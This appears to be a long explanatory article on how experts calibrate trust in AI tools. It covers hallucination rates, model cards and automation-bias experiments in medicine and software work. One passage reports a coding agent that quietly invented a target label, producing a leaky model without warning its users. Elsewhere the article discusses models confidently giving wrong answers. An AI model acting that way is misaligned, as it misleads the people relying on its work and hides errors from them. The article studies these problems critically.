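wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

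This rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it failed to answer correctly. Rates vary widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, has one of the lowest, at 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, on an earlier version of the benchmark.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a rate of 51% does not mean that 51% of all its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 12 of the 21 in every hundred that it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.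 The same model had the highest accuracy and net score on the benchmark.

Someone who has just received an answer needs another figure, the chance that an answer is wrong given that the model chose to answer. The hallucination rate is a poor guide to this chance, as a comparison of two hypothetical models shows.

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 |
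| Declined | 8 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 10% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 12% | 6% |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 13% | 13% |

Answers from Model A and Model B are equally likely to be wrong, although B's lower hallucination rate makes it look far more trustworthy. B declines to answer more readily when it lacks the knowledge, but it also has much less knowledge. A low hallucination rate is still valuable because it means the model will usually decline to answer questions beyond its knowledge. This matters most to experts, who tend to ask obscure questions. If the models behaved as they did on the benchmark, A would give wrong answers to 60% of the questions that neither could answer correctly, and B to 10%.

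These figures also go out of date quickly. When the company launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% was a sharp fall from 92%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not got worse. A scientist's view of how often a model guesses may well be wrong if she formed it a year ago, or even one version ago. Because the benchmark tests recall of facts, it also does not measure how often the biologist's agent misreads an experiment.

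## Does documentation correct trust or inflate it?

Before the biologist uses her agent, she could read what its developer has published about it. A developer can test a tool on thousands of cases and share the results with every user, and she could learn far more from those results than from 30 spot checks. But a long, orderly document, like a polished report, may also raise her trust before she has read about the tool's limits.

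The contents of a tool's documentation can raise or lower trust in the tool, depending on what the tests found, but having documentation at all will usually raise trust, even if the tool is bad.

### What the documents are for

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's training, intended uses, test results and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, when developers mostly compared models by one score on a whole test set. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists its nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

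For an expert deciding whether to trust an output, the most useful of these sections are probably intended use, factors and quantitative analyses. The intended use section should also name out-of-scope uses that people could easily confuse with the intended ones. Factors are whatever might change the model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to or the instrument that recorded the data. For the biologist's agent, the number of sequencing batches would be an obvious factor. The quantitative analyses give separate results for each factor and for combinations of them.

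A *datasheet* does a similar job for a dataset. It records where the data came from, what they contain and who is responsible for them, so the biologist could check whether a model was trained on data from any mouse tissue. A *system card* is a developer's longer report on what a released AI system can do, how it was tested and what risks it poses. A user manual explains how to operate a tool and what it should be used for, and some laws require one for high-risk tools.

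System cards can be thorough about some subjects. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, for example, covered biological risk, cybersecurity, deception and attacks by outside testers, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025). These subjects matter for public safety, but a biologist could read all of this documentation and still not know how often the model misreads an experiment with three batches. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) adds that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the rest of the system, such as access controls and logging. An agent's instructions, its tools and the software around it can also cause wrong results.

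### What developers wrote in 2022

The largest study of model cards covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found 74,970 models there in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
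|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they made a model than where it failed. The sections they did write were often of little use for judging an output. Only 27.2% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the model itself. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't help a user identify wrong outputs. The evaluation sections tended to give overall scores, although Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to break them down.

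The presence of a section was also weak evidence that the developer was conscientious. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched the template of an automatic model-building tool, though the emissions figures in them may still be accurate.

### Better cards and more downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested how better model cards affect downloads. They chose 42 popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, averaging 597 words and taking about 40 minutes each. The team posted 26 of these in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They used 92 similar models without new cards as controls.

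Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the controls did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%), and downloads of the controls rose by 2.4%.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both postings and should have affected the controls too. The two results differ by more than chance would easily explain, so something besides the new cards probably influenced at least one of them. The experiment is some evidence that a good card can increase use, but it doesn't establish by how much.

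Even a clear increase in downloads would not show that people had become better at choosing models. Suppose 100 people a week download a model that suits the work of 60 of them. An informative model card might attract 15 more people whom the model suits and put off 25 whom it doesn't. Downloads would fall to 90, but the share of users whom the model suits would rise from 60% to 83%. A card that merely impressed people might instead attract 29 more users, including only ten whom the model suits. Downloads would rise to 129, but the share whom it suits would fall to 54%.

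A rise in downloads could also be a good sign, since people can't sensibly choose a model if its page doesn't explain what it does. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know who downloaded each model, what they used it for and whether they caught its errors. Downloading a model also doesn't necessarily mean relying on it, because people often download models to test them.

### What developers disclose now

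More recent studies suggest that developers publish plenty of test results but often omit the details readers need to interpret them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may come from a harder test, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged, and from a different mix of companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing it had used for training, but not in 2025.

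Most of the companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but seldom in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed *train-test overlap*, which is how much of the test material a model had already seen during training. This matters to scientists with new data because a model can score well on familiar questions partly from memory, which won't help it with unpublished experiments.

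In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the settings used to generate the answers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, the differences between their results exceeded a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got.

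Model cards may have become more complete since 2022. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, and about 60% covered uses outside the model's scope. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. In 2022, 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the sample included thousands of obscure models.

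Completeness scores also depend heavily on what the scorers look for. Mamirov and colleagues had LLMs grade the public documentation of 50 models, with the most weight on safety topics, and xAI scored about 80%, among the best providers. Wan and colleagues, who also asked about training data, computing and effects on society, gave xAI 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. Both scores could be fair by their own criteria, but neither measures how often an xAI model is right.

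### Why an average score is a poor guide to one output

Suppose a developer tests the biologist's agent on 1,000 datasets with known answers, and it reaches the right conclusion on 920. The card gives its accuracy as 92%. The datasets can also be split by how the laboratories sequenced the samples.

| Test datasets | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 sequenced in a single batch | 864 | 36 | 96% |
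| 100 sequenced in several batches | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| All 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |

The 92% figure is correct, but it depends on the mix of cases the developer happened to choose. With 500 datasets of each kind, the same agent would have scored 76%. The biologist's dataset has three batches, so 56% is a much better starting estimate for her than 92%. A colleague with a single batch should trust the agent more than the average alone would justify.

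Splitting the results further could give a figure that fits the biologist's case more closely, but that figure would probably be based on fewer tests. The 100 datasets with several batches might include just ten with three batches and mouse tissue. If the agent got nine of those right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. A card should therefore give the number of tests beside every rate.

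Even a perfect match would give only the error rate for cases like hers. It would not show whether her own result was wrong. The error rate helps her decide how carefully to check, but she would still have to look for signs of error in the output and the data, or in a confidence score if the agent gives a reliable one.

### Two entries for one tool

The difference between documentation that impresses and documentation that informs is easiest to see in examples. Here are two possible entries for an invented gene-expression agent called Tansy, using the test results above. This one would probably raise trust without informing anyone:

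> Tansy 2 is a state-of-the-art research agent that leading biologists helped us design. Our team rigorously evaluated it on 1,000 diverse datasets, where it achieved 92% accuracy. We are committed to responsible AI. Like all AI systems, Tansy can make mistakes, so please verify important results.

Every sentence in it could be true. But the warning at the end applies equally to every tool and every output, so it gives the biologist no reason to check one result before another. This entry would be more useful:

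> **Task:** deciding whether a treatment changes a gene's activity, from mouse RNA-sequencing data.
> **Conditions:** version 2.3, default settings, one run per dataset. An outside laboratory ran the tests in September 2026 on 1,000 datasets we had not used in training.
> **Wrong conclusions:** 36 of 900 datasets (4%) with one sequencing batch; 44 of 100 (44%) with several.
> **Known failure:** Tansy often reports a difference between batches as an effect of the treatment, without warning.
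> **Check:** a separate plot of the gene's activity for each batch. If all treated samples were in one batch and all untreated samples in another, no analysis can separate the two effects.
> **Not tested:** human tissue; fewer than four animals per group.

From this entry, the biologist knows that her case is risky and which plot to make first. Her colleague with one batch can reasonably check less.

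The informative entry could still inflate trust. Exact numbers look credible, but a dishonest or careless developer could make them up as easily as write "state-of-the-art". The numbers deserve more trust if readers can get the test data or if the outside laboratory has published its own report. The entry helps only people who see it, so a scientist who asks a chatbot how to use Tansy may never learn about the batches.

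### Warning people about a tool's limits

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied whether people use such information well. They gave each of 418 lay people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that judged whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Each participant then saw 15 cases, each with the image, the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable its prediction was, and a saliency map. For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy, all on scales from 0 to 100. Those with the most accurate estimates could earn a bonus.

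| Introduction | Average trust during the task |
|---|---|
| No example predictions | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus a warning that small image changes can greatly alter the result | 73 |

The warning was that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and several measures of the AI's performance. They concluded that only this introduction reliably affected calibration case by case.

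The evidence for this effect is mixed. The group that got the warning differed from the group without examples on three of six performance measures for trust, and on four of six for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no difference after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with. The warned group had also seen two examples, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning. Trust in those two groups differed by only two points, which could easily be due to chance.

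People who learned that the AI was unstable trusted it slightly more than people who had learned least about it. They may have taken the developers' candour as a sign of quality or just felt more familiar with the tool, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, developers shouldn't assume that disclosing a weakness will make users more cautious.

Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. This is not very surprising, because the researchers never revealed the correct diagnoses, so participants could not find out when the AI had been wrong. People might learn more from cases with feedback. The researchers also could not fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed over time.

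Ventura and colleagues argue that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust calibration during the task, and the introduction added only about 3%. But part of that 31% arises because the AI performed better on some sets than on others. A person who rated every case 70 would have looked well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

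### Teaching people where a model fails

A developer could go beyond a written warning and train users to recognise the cases a model gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which patterns of failure are worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all of the model's errors

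error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

For Tansy, the pattern "several sequencing batches" has a coverage of 44/80 (55%) and an error ratio of 44/56 (0.79). The researchers set a threshold error ratio of 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. A pattern with high coverage but a low error ratio, such as "complex problems", would make people avoid the tool on many tasks it does well.

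In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people who studied descriptions of an LLM's strengths and weaknesses did not answer exam questions more accurately with its help. Stringham and colleagues reused the questions and descriptions but instead measured whether people could predict when the LLM, GPT-3.5, would fail. Twenty participants made predictions for 20 questions, studied the descriptions, and then made predictions for the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large.

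The gain was uneven, however. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have matched some questions to descriptions that didn't fit. This suggests that documentation should define failures by features that users can easily recognise. For example, a biologist can easily tell whether her samples came in several batches, but she might not know whether her experiment counts as "complex".

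There was no untaught group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice. The two results are still compatible because a warning improves an answer only if the person can find a better one, as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

Neither experiment tested experts judging outputs in their own field. Ventura and colleagues studied lay people, and the teaching experiment used doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who answered questions on many subjects. The researchers who added cards on Hugging Face didn't know who was downloading the models. An expert might make much better use of a precise warning, or might skip it out of confidence, and these studies can't show which is more common.

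### Cards that readers can test

For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) consulted ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, then interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no formal training in them. The analysts read a standard model card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative in tone, and almost half could not correctly explain what the model did.

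Some analysts had trouble using the documentation at all, which is a more basic failure than misjudging a model's error rate. One mistook the training dataset's name for the model's. Another, asked about unintended uses, wondered how they were supposed to know what was unintended. One expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching, so a system card that takes hours to read would probably suit them poorly.

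The researchers then demonstrated an interactive card with a plain summary, definitions and warnings about small samples. Users could also type in their own sentences or upload their own data to see how the model performed. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, but they had all seen the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model. The study also didn't measure whether the analysts became better at judging the model's outputs.

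Letting readers try a model on their own data is still promising, because it gives them evidence about cases like theirs. But it can mislead people who stop too soon. An analyst who enters ten sentences and gets ten correct answers may feel that she has tested the model, although so few correct answers prove little, as with the biologist's spot checks. Two of the analysts similarly worried that too much guidance on safety and ethics in a card could give people a false sense of security.

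## How often do experts follow AI advice that is wrong?

Most of the experiments described so far tested lay people, and experts might do much better. The best evidence on experts comes from medicine, because researchers can show many physicians the same scan or case history, plant an error in the advice, and compare the answers with an agreed diagnosis. Professionals in these experiments often followed the wrong advice. It lowered their accuracy by 11 to 60 percentage points, and much of that range comes from differences in experimental design.

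### X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had produced all the suggested diagnoses, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had made them and others that an experienced radiologist had.

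Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points higher. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, so wrong advice seems to be the problem whether or not a machine gives it. The gap was large for two cases that depended on findings behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where image readers often miss things.

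When radiologists received wrong advice on two cases, 28% got both cases right and 28% got both wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe the second group as susceptible, but two cases are too few to identify a susceptible person. On average, radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of being right on each case, 25% would have got both right and 25% both wrong, which is close to the actual results.

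Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a larger gap in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the supposed AI a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

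| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

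Neither experiment had a group that worked without advice, so the gaps in accuracy between right and wrong advice overstate the harm done by wrong advice. Suppose a radiologist would get 70% of cases right alone, 90% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The gap is 40 points, but only 20 of them come from wrong advice lowering accuracy. The other 20 come from right advice raising it.

### Clinicians with and without the tool

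Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians' accuracy both with and without AI. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case histories and looked at chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

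| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that heatmaps could reveal such a bias by highlighting something irrelevant, such as low bone density. With the biased models, clinicians who saw the heatmaps were only 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased models, or made the loss slightly worse. They didn't solve the problem, even though trained clinicians were looking at evidence of the fault.

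The 11-point loss is much smaller than the gaps in the other two experiments, partly because it is measured from unaided accuracy. Participants also judged three possible diagnoses for each patient, and a model biased about one could still be right about the others.

Experts can also make errors of omission, missing something because the AI did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

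### Advice from a chatbot

Physicians who consult an LLM get a reasoned argument in good prose, rather than the mark or category that radiologists see from their AI tools. Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians respond to such advice in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were offered the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

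Physicians given the original recommendations got the leading diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given altered ones. Their overall scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, correct diagnoses fell by about 29 points on the cases with altered advice, twice the average drop across all cases. Even that figure includes physicians who never saw the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians.

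Everyone in the trial had been trained, as Sánchez points out, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The result is sometimes wrongly taken as evidence that training doesn't work.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice again contained errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other LLMs. The group shown the warning scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

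The 2026 trial had no group that received error-free advice, so it doesn't show how much harm the errors did. Its results suggest that physicians could catch some of the errors once they knew where to look. Accepting those errors was over-reliance in the strict sense, because a check would have exposed them.

### Too little weight on good advice

In other studies, experts made too little use of AI advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first issued in 2023, reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's estimates. They measured accuracy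 against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It did improve when they saw the clinical history. Only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines two pieces of evidence by multiplying odds. In simplified form, their model is

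log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. The radiologists did this, and they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

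A hypothetical example shows how these two mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If this evidence is independent, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5, d = 1) multiplies the odds by only 3, the square root of 9, and arrives at 43%, which is too low.

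But suppose the AI's result was based mainly on a shadow the radiologist had already noticed, so it should only double the odds. The right answer is then 33%, and the radiologist's 43% is too high. Someone can therefore give an AI too little weight in general and still give it too much in a particular case.

This helps explain why the AI's estimates improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was highly confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. It also fits Guo and colleagues' distinction between following an AI too often and following it at the wrong moments. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better.

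Physicians may also gain little from a chatbot that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those who couldn't had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. They may have rejected good advice or asked poor questions. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

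One possible cause is algorithm aversion. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies find such aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Gaube and colleagues' results suggest some caution about that last claim. Radiologists in their experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. Seeing an AI make obvious errors may also matter more than a general dislike of machines. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave their radiologists good reason to trust the system. If some of those suggestions had been obviously wrong, the radiologists might well have rejected more of the later errors, and perhaps more of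 the good suggestions too.

### Does expertise protect?

Experience seems to give people who read scans some protection against wrong AI advice. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although only five very experienced radiologists took part.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

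Gaube and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians whether the advice was right or wrong, but their accuracy dropped about as much when it was wrong. Their training did not make them noticeably less dependent on the advice.

All of these tasks take minutes, and the evidence needed to reject the advice is in the image. The biologist's twenty pages are more like the work in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset did not record who had left, which was noted in the instructions.

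On its own, the agent solved the problem by inventing a label. For example, it might label employees as likely to leave if they worked long hours and had few meetings, then train a model to predict that label from their hours and meetings. Data scientists call this *label leakage*, and it can produce a model that is more than 90% accurate but provides no information about who leaves.

Fifteen participants managed to train a model, and 11 of those models had the leakage. Four of the six people who rated their own data science expertise as high built a model with this fault, as did seven of the nine novices. None of those 11 people noticed it. Only two participants spotted or deliberately avoided the leakage, and both were data scientists.

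Experts understood their own results better than novices on average, scoring 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had given the whole job to several sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," this participant said. The people who understood their work best had usually explored the data themselves and questioned the agent's choices, but they finished much less of the task.

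Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. Most participants caught an error stated openly in the text, but nobody caught one that required comparing the text with the numbers. The text discussed a negative correlation, while the calculated values, around −0.005, showed practically none. Participants would be prone to missing such errors in any analysis, but an agent produces many more claims to check.

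The study covers one company and one task, and presents its findings as hypotheses. The numbers are far too small to show that experts and novices are equally likely to miss leakage. But the study does show that someone can have the knowledge to catch an error and still not use it, as one would expect if checking depends on the effort it takes as well as on skill.

### Can experts sense what a tool does to their work?

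Experts may keep using a tool that makes their work worse because they don't notice the effect. Software developers were poor judges of even a simpler effect, how a tool changed the time they took to finish a task.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%).

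The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, the ten who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Chance could explain either result. METR thinks both figures probably underestimate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

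The follow-up therefore leaves largely untested how well developers judge their own gains from newer tools. Developers who now report large gains may be right, but the first trial is a good reason not to rely on their impressions alone. Testing this is also becoming harder, because if people won't work without a tool, their work with it can't be compared to their work without it.

Experts may misjudge time, but they seem to have some sense of when they have missed an error. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, physicians were more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones. In Ma and colleagues' study, however, participants who had trusted AI more before the session were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), though the graders did not rate their work higher.

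Novices also underestimated how much they would leave to the agent. On a five-point scale of human involvement, they rated their usual way of working about one point more hands-on than the researchers observed. Experts' ratings were, on average, close to what the researchers observed. Many of the novices were unfamiliar with the task, which may explain some of the difference.

### Skills that fade

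Experts who follow a tool for long enough may lose some of the skill they need to notice its errors. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. The 19 experienced endoscopists in the study, all in Poland, had started using an AI that flags possible adenomas (bowel growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen during a colonoscopy.

The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. In the three months before the endoscopists began using it, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

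Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) presents this as a sign of how quickly AI can erode ability, but the study can't establish that. The procedures weren't randomised, and the AI was available only on some days. If patients who were more likely to have adenomas tended to get the AI after it arrived, those examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. A change of season or a general trend could also have contributed. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored the study, says more research is needed to confirm the effect. Even if it is real, three months of data can't show whether it lasts, or whether the endoscopists lost skill or just paid less attention on days without the AI.

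The loss also has to be weighed against the tool's benefits. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar systems raised the share of colonoscopies with an adenoma found by 14 points and by 9 points. If the 6-point loss were real and these gains carried over, the endoscopists would find more adenomas overall as long as they used the AI in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. When the AI failed, they would still find fewer than they did before they started using it.

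Some people who use AI may never learn the skills they need to check its work. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learnt, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The trial covered only one task and one quiz, so it can't show how using AI for years affects engineers.

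### Why planted errors don't give real error rates

The researchers in these experiments deliberately included wrong advice. It made up 25% of the cases in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' and half of the altered set in the 2025 chatbot trial. A tool in clinical use may make far fewer errors, so the mammogram experiment does not show that radiologists who use AI misread most of their scans.

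The very experienced radiologists were 36.8 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, the radiologists would misclassify 110 more mammograms per 1,000 than they would with a system that was always right. If 3% were wrong, they would misclassify 11 more.

A similar calculation with Jabbour and colleagues' results includes the benefits. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If clinicians got biased predictions in a share s of cases and ordinary ones in the rest, they would lose more than they gained when

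11.3 × s > 2.9 × (1 − s), so s > 0.20

These calculations assume that people would respond to each error in practice as they did in the experiments, which is doubtful. A reader who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row may check the next one less carefully than somebody in an experiment where the advice is often wrong. Time pressure may make things worse, according to an editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. But a physician with a real patient has more to lose from a mistake, and can ask a colleague or order another test. The errors planted in experiments may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a tool actually makes.

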